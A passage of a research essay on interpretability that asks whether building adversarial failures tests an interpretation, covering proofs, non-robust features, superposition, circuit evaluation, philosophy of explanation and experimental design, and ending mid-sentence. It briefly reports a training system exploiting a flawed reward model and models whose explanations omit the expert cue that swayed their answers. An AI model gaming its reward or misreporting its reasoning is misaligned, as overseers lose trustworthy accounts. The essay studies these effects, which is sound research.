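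Yip and colleagues used a similar proof to test their account of addition modulo 59. They bounded the error from replacing the exact integral with the neurons' rectangles. The actual error was between 3% and 5%, but their short proof guaranteed only an upper limit of 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. They count any limit below 100% as informative, and attribute most of the gap to their incomplete understanding of how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel. The proof therefore gives their account some support, even though the network can't be attacked with ordinary inputs.

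Later researchers have extended formal guarantees to other kinds of interpretation. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes algorithms that find circuits in image networks and prove that the circuits agree with the full network throughout a continuous range of inputs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) also offers guarantees about circuits, but states that they hold only for a specified kind of disturbance and a specified dataset.

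Ladner and Althoff applied verifiers to sparse autoencoders and similar stand-ins for language models. Retraining a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 lowered the upper bound they could prove on its error by about 90%. Even so, they could guarantee for only two or three of the 20 most active features that the feature would stay active when someone replaced words with synonyms. They attribute this partly to GPT-2, which changed its prediction of the next word in 21% of cases when they replaced a single word. Their verifiers cannot yet handle a whole language model, so they check each layer separately.

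### Patterns that no person can name

Proofs and attacks both start from an interpretation that somebody can state. But many of a network's failures may depend on patterns that people have no words for. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that gradient attacks exploit "non-robust features", which are real patterns in the data that help predict the label but are brittle and incomprehensible to people.

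To make this precise, let y be +1 or −1 depending on which of two labels is correct, and let f(x) be a number that measures a feature of image x. The feature is useful but not robust if

average of y·f(x) > 0, but average of min y·f(x + δ) < 0,

where the minimum is over all the small changes δ that an attacker may make. Suppose the average of y·f(x) is 0.2 for a faint texture and 2.0 for the shape of an ear, and the attacker can lower each by 0.5. The ear still points to the correct label at 1.5, but the texture now points to the wrong one at −0.3.

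Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features exist by training a network on adversarial examples:

1. They took a training photograph, for example of a dog, and chose a target label, such as "cat".
2. They used a gradient attack to alter the photograph slightly, so that an already trained network would classify it as a cat. A person would still see a dog.
3. They labelled the altered photograph "cat", and did the same with the rest of the training set.
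4. They trained a new network on these photographs and labels, then tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The new network classified ordinary photographs surprisingly well, although its training labels looked wrong to a person. It could not have learned to recognise cats from the visible dogs. In one version of the experiment, the target labels were random, so the visible object gave no clue to the label. In another, all images of a given class received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible objects would have misclassified ordinary photographs. The network must have learned from the faint changes that the attack had made, which means that ordinary photographs of cats contain similar patterns.

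*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, describes a second experiment, in which the researchers removed non-robust features from the training images. Networks trained on the altered images were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs. Several research groups published commentaries, and even those initially sceptical largely replicated and extended the findings.

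One commentator, Preetum Nakkiran, showed that the theory does not cover every adversarial example. Nakkiran searched for changes that fool one network but not others trained in the same way. These changes hardly worked on other networks and showed almost no sign of patterns that generalise to ordinary photographs, so they seem to be accidental faults of a single network. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and separates them from attacks that use non-robust features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also questions the theory, by examining whether non-robust features remain useful under other kinds of training, such as training without labels.

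Casper reviewed the evidence up to early 2023 and concluded that adversarial examples are mostly features, partly because Nakkiran had to search deliberately for ones that are not. He inferred that people may never fully understand a non-robust network in intuitive terms, although a full explanation in other terms may be possible.

If he is right, a true interpretation may be unrelated to most of a network's failures. A researcher may be correct that a classifier recognises cats by their ears, even though a gradient attack makes it label a dog as a cat by adding a texture that nobody can see. The attack does not refute the claim about ears, and the claim would not have helped anyone find the attack. Requiring an interpretation to predict every failure would therefore rule out every interpretation people could give of such a network. Requiring it to predict one failure is less demanding, since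 attacks with baseballs and printed words show that some failures have causes people can name.

### How overlapping features create weaknesses

Some researchers think that even attacks that look like noise follow a pattern that people can calculate. When a layer represents more features than it has dimensions (superposition), the features' directions must overlap, and an attacker can use this to change one feature by changing another.

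A two-dimensional layer might represent feature A by the direction v_A = (1, 0) and feature C by v_C = (0.6, −0.8). Their overlap is v_A · v_C = 0.6. If an input contains C at strength 1 and no A, the layer's activations are (0.6, −0.8). A later layer that measures A by taking their dot product with v_A gets 0.6, as if A were partly present.

Suppose we add a third feature, B, with the direction v_B = (0, 1), and the network must name the strongest of the three. It takes the dot product of the activations with each direction and names the feature with the highest score.

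| Strength of A, B, C | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Network's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.3, 0 | 1.00 | 1.30 | −0.44 | B | B |
| 1.0, 1.3, 0.3 | 1.18 | 1.06 | −0.14 | A | B |

Adding a little of C changes the answer from B to A because C's direction lies partly along A's and partly against B's. The change would look arbitrary to someone who knew only what the features mean and not how their directions overlap.

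Stevinson and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear networks. To turn answer B into answer A with the smallest change, an attacker should change each feature i in proportion to

vᵢ · (v_A − v_B).

In the example, this gives 1 for A, −1 for B and 1.4 for C, so the attack changes C the most, even though C seems irrelevant. Anyone who knows the weights can calculate the attack, as with the eigenvector masks for handwritten digits. If all the directions were perpendicular and of equal length, the attack would not change C, and the network could be wrong only if the correct answer had changed too.

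### How far the experiments support this

Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks on a task much like the one in the table, with up to 90 classes represented in 30 dimensions. They found attacks by following the gradient and compared them with those given by the formula. The cosine similarity was between 0.92 and 0.97, whereas random changes averaged zero. When every class had its own dimension, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

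Both results are less surprising than they look. In a linear network, the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two scores, so a gradient attack should follow it closely. When the directions are perpendicular and equally long, the scores rank the classes correctly by construction. The experiments confirm that the networks learned the geometry the theory assumes, but they do not test a network whose features nobody knew beforehand.

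The result of their experiment on transfer was harder to predict. If two networks arrange their features alike, an attack on one should also fool the other. They trained pairs of networks with seven classes in two dimensions. When the classes appeared independently in the training data, the networks arranged them differently, and 18% of attacks carried over. When the classes tended to appear in a fixed cyclic pattern, the arrangements were nearly the same, and 94% carried over.

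They also studied a vision transformer that sorts small photographs into ten classes, adding a layer before the output to compress the classes into as few as two dimensions. Under a weak attack, the model kept 62% of its correct answers with two dimensions and 82% with ten. Under an attack five times as strong, it kept only 5% and 10.5%. Giving each class its own dimension therefore removed only a small part of the vulnerability, though earlier layers may contain superposition of their own. Arora et al. (2026) also point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that this kind of analysis measures overlap at the output rather than among features recovered from inside the network.

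The attacks on the squeezed networks shifted the original transformer's scores in a similar way, but not by enough to change its answers. So the geometry correctly predicted an effect, even though the attacks did not make the original transformer fail.

Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, affects vulnerability to adversarial attack, and whether the reverse is also true. Their small networks compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the researchers made the features rarer, the networks represented more of them, because rare features seldom interfere with each other. The networks also became more vulnerable to attack, except for a temporary dip in vulnerability when features formed opposite pairs. The researchers then trained networks on adversarial examples, which made them more robust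 and reduced superposition.

For a larger test, they used versions of ResNet18 that other researchers had made robust to varying degrees. Nobody can count the true features of such a network, so they measured how well a sparse autoencoder could reconstruct its activations, on the assumption that superposition makes this harder. Reconstruction was better for more robust networks. Adversarial images also activated more features than ordinary ones. In the last group of layers, a multi-step gradient attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351. A one-step attack raised it only to 128, so if attacks generally work by activating many overlapping features, this measure does not always detect it.

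Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not change superposition directly in ResNet18, and that adversarial examples may have other causes. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that training on adversarial examples does not always reduce superposition. When the task was simple and the network had ample capacity, this training made the network represent more features. Stevinson and colleagues found that an attack does not require superposition, since the network that adds modulo 113 represents its waves in perpendicular directions and attacks on it still succeed.

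Casper had also objected to an earlier experiment of this kind that a network representing more features may be easier to attack because the attacker has more features to use, whether or not they overlap. In the small networks with a separate dimension for each class, adding classes without overlap created no weakness, which is evidence against this explanation, but the objection remains unanswered for large networks.

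The two theories may describe the same phenomenon. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the new network in the 2019 experiment could learn from wrongly labelled images because the attack had activated overlapping combinations of useful features. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, gave a small network 30 strong features and 70 faint ones. After training on adversarial examples, the network had dropped exactly the 70 faint features, leaving fewer to overlap. But the set-up made this outcome likely, because the faint features never exceeded 0.2, while the attack could change an input by a total length of roughly 1.

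Superposition therefore only partly answers the problem of unnameable patterns. Someone who knows every feature's direction can calculate an attack that looks like noise and explain why it works. In the small networks, the researchers had chosen the features themselves. In a large network, they would first have to find the features and work out what each one means, and some of these may be the patterns that people cannot name.

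### What the standard can still require

The example of addition modulo 59 shows that an interpretation can be right without yielding an attack, so requiring an attack is too strict. An interpretation should still lead to a correct prediction about the network's failures, but that prediction can be that the network has none on a given set of inputs. An attack or a proof can meet this weaker requirement. An interpretation of a single neuron can meet it by correctly predicting how much a change to the input will reduce the correct answer's lead over the other answers.

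However, anyone who has seen test results showing that a network is accurate could predict that there will be no failures. The prediction deserves credit only if the interpretation adds something that the test results do not, such as a proof much shorter than a check of every input, or a statement of where failures should begin.

In the networks that pick the largest of four numbers, Gross and colleagues found that the head copies numbers reliably only from about 7 upwards. This could explain mistakes on sequences made up entirely of smaller numbers, but those are only (7/64)⁴, or about 0.014%, of all sequences, and the networks are wrong on an average of 0.08%. So although the interpretation is good enough to guarantee an accuracy of 95%, this part of it does not explain most of the networks' mistakes.

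## Does building failures measure explanation or another skill?

An interpretation is right when its prediction matches the network's answer, even if that answer is wrong. Carter and colleagues predicted that adding a baseball to an image of a grey whale would make a classifier label it a great white shark. The classifier did mislabel it, so their interpretation was right. Some of the small circuits that Jacob Drori found for choosing pronouns gave the wrong pronoun for sentences that the whole model usually completed correctly, so in those cases the interpretation was wrong.

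| | Interpretation predicted this answer | Interpretation predicted another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Network is wrong | supports the interpretation, often strongly | counts against it |
| Network is right | supports it, usually weakly | counts against it |

The failure-building test is a search for inputs in the top left cell. Someone who collects only the network's mistakes will never find inputs in the bottom right cell, where the network is right and the interpretation is wrong. Several teams have searched for disagreements directly.

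### Removing the same parts from circuit and model

Wang and colleagues first checked how well their circuit for choosing between two names performed by itself. They fixed every attention head outside the circuit at that head's average activation and measured F, the average lead of the right name over the wrong one. The circuit's F differed from the whole model's 3.56 by 0.46, so the circuit had 87% of the model's performance.

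To show why this is not enough, they imagine a model with two identical circuits, either of which can do the task alone. A description of just one matches the model's performance but omits half of what the model does. The omission becomes visible when one removes that circuit from both the description and the model, because the description then has nothing left while the model works as before. Wang and colleagues therefore call a circuit C complete only if the gap

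|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

is small for every set K of heads in the circuit, where M is the whole model.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such sets, too many to try. When the researchers removed ten random sets, or whole groups of heads that do the same job, the gaps were small and the circuit looked complete. They then used a greedy search, which built up K one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible. It found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. (The match with the circuit's 87% performance is a coincidence.)

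The greedy search proves that the circuit and the model can behave differently when both are damaged in the same way. It is weaker evidence about the undamaged model, which may not use the parts missing from the circuit. When Wang and colleagues removed all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads that do not normally copy the name started doing so.

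The greedy search also failed to distinguish a better circuit from a worse one. The researchers built a simpler circuit without these backup heads, and by itself it came within 0.1 of the model's performance, closer than the full circuit did. Random removals showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, but the greedy search found similarly large gaps for both circuits.

### Finding the sentences on which they disagree most

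Researchers can also look for disagreements by changing the sentence instead of removing heads. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the worst cases because averages can hide failures on individual inputs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also warns of this problem. They tested the name circuit, a circuit that names the next parameter in a Python function's documentation, and a circuit that completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year.

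They ran the whole model on a sentence, then ran it again with the signal on every connection outside the circuit replaced by the signal from a second sentence, the donor. They combined 1,000 sentences with 1,000 donors, which gave a million pairs, and measured the disagreement for each pair with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(w) · log[p(w)/q(w)],

where p(w) and q(w) are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to the next word w. Suppose the model gives "Mary" 90%. If the circuit gives it 80%, and we count all other words as one, D is about 0.04. If the circuit gives it 0.1%, D is about 5.9.

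In the original tests of these circuits, the donor had resembled the sentence more closely. For the name task, for example, it mentioned the same place and object. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso report results for matched donors as well:

| Circuit | Any donor: average D | Any donor: largest D | Matched donor: average D | Matched donor: largest D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a name | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
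| Python parameters | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The sentences on which the name circuit does worst look ordinary. One describes Stephen and Jacob having a lot of fun at the house and ends with "Jacob gave a necklace to". The model correctly predicts "Stephen", but with a matched donor the circuit confidently predicts "Jacob". A search for the model's mistakes would have missed this sentence.

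Eight of the ten worst sentences with matched donors mentioned a kiss, a necklace or a ring. These are the only romantic objects among the eight in the data, so chance would give about four. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. The pattern is not perfect, since the other two mentioned a basketball.

The circuit for years did much better. Even in its ten worst cases with arbitrary donors, its most likely answer matched the model's. These cases also had a simple explanation. After 1694 only five endings are possible, while the donor's year ended in 01 and allowed almost any ending.

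Sampling can miss the worst cases. The researchers calculate that about 1,050 independent samples are enough to put an upper limit on the 99th percentile of D with 95% confidence. That limit does not cover the 1% of inputs with the highest D, where an attacker would look.

### When the test itself causes the disagreement

Some of these disagreements may come from the donor rather than a fault in the circuit. In seven of the ten worst cases for the Python circuit, the donor was the same piece of code, which had a parameter called "file", and the circuit usually answered "file" although the original code contained no such parameter. The circuit may omit something important, or an unusual donor may send it signals it would never receive in the working model.

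Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, studied this effect, which they call context distortion. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that automatic methods had found for four language-model tasks. In 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs, depending on the method, the usual divergence score gave a better rating to the circuit that reproduced the model's answers less well on new prompts. They then took 100 persistent cases and restored selected signals from the intact model, which corrected the ranking in 96.

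Their standard for the better circuit also has this problem, because they measured its answers with replaced signals too. The result still shows that a circuit's score depends partly on what surrounds it during the test. A single input is also weak evidence for or against a circuit. According to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), a circuit may match its model on one input while computing something very different, and adding more of the model's connections can worsen the match on that input while improving it overall.

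### Reproducing the model's own mistakes

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) connected the two kinds of failure by asking whether a circuit makes the same mistakes as its model. On 100,000 sentences of the name task, GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the right one 884 times. A circuit that always ranked the right name higher would therefore agree with the model on 99.1% of sentences and reproduce none of its mistakes.

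The real circuits came close to this. With the parts outside each circuit held at their averages, Wang and colleagues' circuit and three found by automatic methods matched 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct answers, but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its wrong ones. Wang and colleagues' circuit matched 15.2% of the wrong answers. When Zhang and colleagues used signals from other sentences instead of averages, it matched 40.6% of them, but its agreement on correct answers fell to about 91%.

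Models may err mostly when the two names score almost equally, in which case any small difference between circuit and model would change the answer. To account for this, Zhang and colleagues compared mistakes with correct answers that were equally close. The gap between mistakes and correct answers narrowed considerably on some multiple-choice tasks, but remained for every circuit on the name task.

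They then searched for heads that would make the circuit reproduce more mistakes if restored. Making 63 additions, each a head at a particular position in the sentence, raised the share of mistakes reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% on new sentences. Agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random extensions of the same kind reproduced at most 41.3% of mistakes, and simply biasing the circuit towards the repeated name reproduced 20.4%, so the improvement depended on which heads were added.

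Some of the missing heads carry information about the object. Zhang and colleagues examined the 137 mistakes that only the extended circuit reproduced, and in 107 of them, replacing the information that the added heads took from the object's position with the corresponding information for "snack" restored the right name. The object plays no part in the account by Wang and colleagues, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso relied on this when they paired sentences with arbitrary donors. The experiment doesn't show which property of the object matters, but it makes it somewhat more plausible that "the keys" can disturb the choice of name, as the failures in the study by Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggested.

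The same circuit had led Wang and colleagues to a successful attack, which used an extra sentence about Mary. The circuit correctly predicted this one kind of induced mistake but missed most of the mistakes the model makes by itself. Zhang and colleagues call reproducing errors a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit. It is necessary only if the circuit is supposed to explain everything the model does on the task. An account of how the model finds the right name can be true without explaining what occasionally interferes with that process.

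### Testing a claim about a single weight

Disagreements can also show where an interpretation is too narrow or too broad. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to describe when a single weight matters. They set the weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short programs that pick out such places. One description was "the word is *import* or *from*".

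To test a description, they remove the weight everywhere except where the description says it matters. If L₀ is the model's normal error, L₁ its error without the weight, and L_f its error with the weight restored only at those places, then

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀)/(L₁ − L₀).

They then restore the weight only in the other places and calculate the same quantity, called the inverse. A good description has a high recovery and a low inverse. A low recovery or a high inverse means that the description misses places where the weight matters.

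Suppose removing the weight raises the error from 2.000 to 2.004. Restoring it where the description applies lowers the error to 2.001, so the recovery is 0.75. Restoring it everywhere else lowers the error only to 2.0036, so the inverse is 0.10. This description barely passes, because Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim require a recovery of at least 0.75 and an inverse of at most 0.25. They also reject descriptions that apply to more than half of the text, since a description that applied everywhere would otherwise get a perfect score. The description with *import* and *from* had a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0.

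Each weight's description was the best of about 100 candidates, so some would pass by luck. In the sparse model of Python code that Gao and colleagues had built, 37.3% of the nonzero weights passed on the text used to write the descriptions, and 15.0% passed reliably on ten new samples. For Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model, the share fell from 12.0% to 0.4%, so almost all of its apparent success was due to chance features of the original text.

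This test does not require the model to make a mistake, and a description fails whenever it is wrong about where the weight matters. But the new samples were ordinary text of the same kind, not inputs chosen to refute the description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim stress that knowing when a weight matters is different from knowing what it computes.

### Is predicting the same as explaining?

Philosophers of science have long disagreed about how explanation relates to prediction. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, held that the two have the same logical form. In both, general laws and particular conditions together imply that an event occurs. We explain the event if we know about it first and find the laws and conditions afterwards, and we predict it if we derive it in advance. They considered an explanation incomplete if it could not have served as a prediction.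 Their example is a car that overturned "because" a tyre burst. Many cars with burst tyres stay upright, so the burst tyre alone would not have allowed anyone to predict the accident.

In this scheme, a circuit can supply the laws and an input can supply the conditions. The finding that one attention head pushes GPT-2 towards the letter Q on words beginning with A or S is then like the burst tyre, because we can't use it to predict which of these words the model gets wrong. But the scheme covers correct answers as well as mistakes, so it gives no reason to require adversarial examples. Hempel and Oppenheim also require the laws to be true, which a correct prediction can't guarantee.

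*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which two small networks, one with feedback connections and one without, have exactly the same output probabilities for every input at a chosen delay. Any attack that works on one at this delay works equally well on the other, so no number of these attacks could show which network is being attacked. Recording a single internal unit distinguishes them with odds of about 20 to 1 after 17 trials.

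Scriven's *Definitions, explanations, and theories* (1958) began a long attack on the view that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure. Scriven's best-known counterexample is paresis, a brain disorder that develops only in people with untreated syphilis. Most of them never develop it, so a doctor cannot predict paresis from syphilis, but syphilis still explains why a particular patient has it. Similarly, suppose only one head in a model can cause a certain mistake, and other heads usually cancel its effect. That head would explain the mistake when it occurs, but knowing about it would not be enough to build an input that causes the mistake. Hempel and Oppenheim could reply that the explanation is incomplete until we know when the other heads fail to cancel the effect.

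Sylvain Bromberger's counterexample shows that one can also predict without explaining. If the sun stands at 45 degrees, a ten-metre flagpole casts a ten-metre shadow. One can calculate either length from the other, but, as *Two Flagpoles are More Paradoxical than One* recalls, the pole's height explains the shadow's length and not the reverse. A neuron may be like the shadow. Suppose its activation falls whenever a classifier is uncertain. An attacker could look for photographs that lower this activation and find many that the classifier gets wrong, even if the neuron has no influence on the answer.

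van Fraassen (1980), in *Pragmatics of Explanation*, tells a story in which the shadow does explain the height, because a man built a tower just high enough for its shadow to reach a certain terrace. What counts as an explanation then depends on the question. Wang and colleagues asked why GPT-2 prefers "Mary" to "John". In some of the worst cases with arbitrary donors, the circuit's most likely answer was "them", which is a failure only if the question is why the model says "Mary" and not some other word. The sentence about Stephen and Jacob is a failure on either reading.

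James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) offers a way to tell why a pole's height explains the length of its shadow and not the reverse. An explanation must let us work out what would happen if someone intervened on the cause without affecting the outcome by another route. Lengthening the pole lengthens the shadow, but moving a lamp to lengthen the shadow doesn't change the pole. An adversarial example intervenes on the network's input, not on the part of the network that the interpretation describes, and pasting a baseball into an image changes many activations at once. By Woodward's standard, the decisive experiment on the bracket circuit would be to set its internal signal directly, which Gao and colleagues do not report doing. Cases in which the network's answer stayed the same would matter as much as cases in which it changed.

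Henk de Regt's account is the most favourable to the failure-building test. *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017) holds that understanding depends on skill in using a theory, and that one sign of this skill is seeing roughly what follows from the theory without an exact calculation. Someone who looks at the bracket circuit and realises that long lists will cause the model to make mistakes has this skill. The people who copied adversarial doodles by hand did not need the skill. De Regt thinks a theory can give understanding without being literally true, so passing the test would show that an interpretation is usable, but not that it is correct.

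Douglas (2009), in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, takes an intermediate position. She describes explanations as tools that help people generate new predictions, without claiming that explanation and prediction have the same form. By this standard, an interpretation of a network would be a poor tool if nobody could derive new predictions from it. A prediction that the network will get something right would count as much as a prediction that it will fail.

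### Breaking a chip without understanding it

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether knowing how to break a system amounts to understanding it. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor with 3,510 transistors, while it started the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Engineers know exactly how this chip works, so the researchers could check their findings against that knowledge.

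Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time in a simulated microprocessor and checked whether each of three games still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling some transistors stopped only one game, so one might conclude that the chip contains a "Donkey Kong transistor".

Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors perform simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, that any program may use. Understanding the chip means knowing how it fetches an instruction, decodes it, and sends numbers to the parts that store or add them, and how those parts are built from smaller ones. The list of transistors whose removal causes damage doesn't include any of this. Recording the transistors' activity was also misleading. Five transistors responded strongly to the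 brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none of them is directly related to it.

Someone with the list could still cause a chosen failure, such as stopping Donkey Kong while leaving Space Invaders running, by removing the right transistor. If causing specific failures were enough for understanding, this person would understand the chip.

The failure-building test requires more than this, because the researcher must predict a failure before seeing it. Jonas and Kording found their failures by removing transistors and seeing what broke, and they think the results are unlikely to apply to other games. Suppose a transistor passes the carry from the lowest binary digit to the next, so that removing it loses the carry. Someone who knows this can predict that the chip will calculate 1 + 1 as 0 and 3 + 1 as 2 but still get 2 + 2 right, in any program. Someone who knows only that removing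 the transistor breaks Donkey Kong can't predict any of these results. The study is therefore a good argument against counting breakages as a test of understanding, but a much weaker one against testing predictions about new cases.

The comparison is imperfect because Jonas and Kording damaged the chip, while an adversarial example leaves the network intact. In both cases, the failure shows where a system is vulnerable, but someone still has to work out what the vulnerable part does.

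### What command of a network's weaknesses is worth

A successful attack thus shows most directly that someone can exploit a weakness. Engineers can reply that interpretability is meant to provide this kind of practical ability. The biologist Yuri Lazebnik, cited by Jonas and Kording, argued that we understand a system once we can fix a broken one. Wang and colleagues built their attack because Räuker and colleagues had proposed judging interpretability by its usefulness. Even Hempel and Oppenheim wrote that explanation matters because it helps us anticipate events and, to some extent, control them. Hempel later wrote in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* that science has two main motives, the wish for foresight and control and the wish to understand.

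This is a good reply for someone who has to decide whether a network is safe to use. Being able to reliably predict which photographs a classifier will get wrong is valuable, even if the explanation behind the predictions is crude. But Lazebnik's standard is about repair, which is often harder than attack. Hernandez and colleagues knew that printed words misled their network, and they knew which neurons responded to text, but removing some of these neurons recovered less than a third of the lost accuracy.

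Safety also depends on weaknesses that nobody has found. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a reward model, a network that scores another system's behaviour during training. If researchers correct the reward model on the basis of an incomplete circuit, the system in training may find the inputs on which the correction fails. One successful attack would not reveal this risk. The extra sentence about Mary worked as predicted, but an engineer using the same circuit to predict GPT-2's ordinary mistakes on the name task would have missed 59% to 90% of them, depending on how the circuit was run.

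## How should an experiment be designed so that an attack counts as evidence?

A successful attack is strong evidence for an interpretation only if the attack would probably have failed had the interpretation been wrong. Researchers largely determine whether this condition holds before they run the attack, when they decide what to predict, how many attempts to make and what to compare the result with.

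### How far one result should change our confidence

Take the claim that a classifier treats a bee with coloured circles beside it as a fly. Suppose researchers give this claim a 30% chance of being right. If I stands for "the claim is right" and A for "the attack works", Bayes' rule gives the chance that the claim is right after a success:

P(I | A) = P(A | I)·P(I) / [P(A | I)·P(I) + P(A | not I)·P(not I)].

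The table uses invented success rates to compare a vague prediction with a specific one.

| Prediction | Works if the claim is right | Works if the claim is wrong | Confidence after a success | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some bright object will change the answer | 80% | 60% | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| A traffic light will change the answer to "fly" | 60% | 5% | 0.84 | 0.15 |

For the specific prediction, a success raises confidence from 0.3 to 0.6 × 0.3 / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7) = 0.84, and a failure lowers it to 0.4 × 0.3 / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.7) = 0.15. A success with the traffic light is less likely than a success with some bright object, but it raises confidence far more. A failure lowers confidence by about the same amount in both cases.

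The 0.84 depends heavily on the 5%, which nobody knows in advance. If a traffic light would work 30% of the time even though the claim is wrong, a success raises confidence only to 0.46. Researchers can estimate this rate by pasting in many objects that the claim gives them no reason to choose. If 20 such objects all fail, the true rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), and a success would then raise confidence only to 0.65. Bringing the limit down to 5% takes 59 failures in a row.

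In *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025) counts data as evidence for a hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis has passed a severe test, meaning a test it would probably have failed if it were false or flawed. In the example, a wrong claim would fail the vague test 40% of the time and the specific test 95% of the time.

The severity of a test doesn't depend on how plausible the claim was beforehand. *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2019) distinguishes well-tested claims from probable ones. If the researchers had started with 1% confidence instead of 30%, a success with the traffic light would have raised it only to 11%, but the test would have been just as severe. Either way, the researchers should look for a test that a wrong interpretation would fail.

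A severe test for one flaw can still be useless for detecting another. For example, the test with the igloo in the corridor could not separate the effects of colour and texture.

### A procedure

Researchers could test the claim about bees as follows:

1. Write down the interpretation and the failure it predicts before making any attack. Here the interpretation is that coloured circles push bees towards "fly", and that brightness and shape do not.
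2. Name the wrong answer and the expected size of the effect. For example, the network should answer "fly" for at least half of the photographs, and the score of "fly" should gain at least 3 points on the score of "bee".
3. Fix the number of attempts. Choose five objects with coloured circles and 50 new photographs of bees, and count all 250 results.
4. Add a matched control that should not fail. Paste the same objects into the same places with their circles turned grey.
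5. Find out how easily the network fails without the interpretation. Optimise a patch of the same size with a gradient attack, paste in photographs drawn at random, and ask people who have not heard the claim to choose five objects of their own.
6. Repeat the experiment with a deliberately wrong interpretation, such as "a bee plus green leaves means a fly".
7. Check that activations inside the network change as predicted.
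8. Report every attempt, including the failures and any change of plan.

Researchers who state the size of an effect also need to say how they will measure it. Lee and colleagues discuss the idea that a translation system will make mistakes where its features for gender and profession are entangled. Researchers could measure entanglement by the angle between two sets of directions or by the distance between two distributions. These measures lead to different predictions about unfamiliar sentences, so the idea is testable only once researchers choose one.

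The matched control in step 4 serves the same purpose as the extra sentence about John in the name task. If even the optimised patch in step 5 cannot produce "fly", the network resists patches of that size, so a failed attack with a traffic light is little evidence against the claim. Also in step 5, the random photographs help estimate how often an attack works when the claim is wrong, and the people who have not heard the claim show whether common sense would have led to the same objects, as it might have with noodles and woks.

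Step 7 needs more evidence than a rise in activation when the attack works. Suppose the claim concerns a particular neuron, and a traffic light makes "fly" gain 8 points on "bee". If "fly" still gains 7 points when the researchers hold the neuron at its original activation, the neuron accounts for only about 1 of the 8 points.

### Keeping to the plan

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, followed strict rules of this kind in a study of how language models explain their own answers. The study modified multiple-choice questions by adding a sentence in which "a domain expert" endorses a wrong option. Three models then chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but in three of the four models tested, fewer than 2% of the explanations attributed the answer to the expert. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the explanations still draw on the model's internal record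 of what the expert said. The experiments changed activations instead of building adversarial examples, but the rules apply equally well to attacks.

Eftekharizadeh divided the questions into three sets, one for developing methods, one for settling remaining choices such as which layer to change, and one for a single final test. Methods could change during development, but nobody could replace a method that failed the final test and try again. If researchers drop each method that fails until one succeeds, that success is not evidence, because they found it by searching. For the same reason, Eftekharizadeh did not choose the layer based on where the intervention worked, or increase the intervention's strength until the text changed.

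None of the three main models met the standard. A fourth model met it on one measure, but a check showed that the real and control interventions had changed the activations by different amounts. Eftekharizadeh reported both the pass and this problem, and did not change the standard.

A written plan gives little protection if researchers can depart from it. Rubin (2025) argues that when a procedure allows changes after researchers have seen the data, even changes that improve the study, nobody knows how often it would pass a false claim. Readers then cannot use the plan to judge how severe the test was in Mayo's sense. A researcher who finds halfway through a test that the pasted traffic lights are too small should therefore use the results so far only for development and restart the test with new photographs.

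### Why a random control may be too weak

Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction in the activations that records which option the expert had named. In one model, this direction predicted the differences in activations between versions of a question very well (R² = 0.95). Changing the activations along it also affected the explanation clearly more than changing them along a random direction with similar statistical properties, and many studies would have stopped at these two results.

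Eftekharizadeh then ran the same fitting program on scrambled labels, so that the resulting direction could not represent which option the expert had named. Changing the activations along this meaningless direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The rule fixed in advance was that the share

R = |effect of the scrambled direction| / |effect of the real direction|

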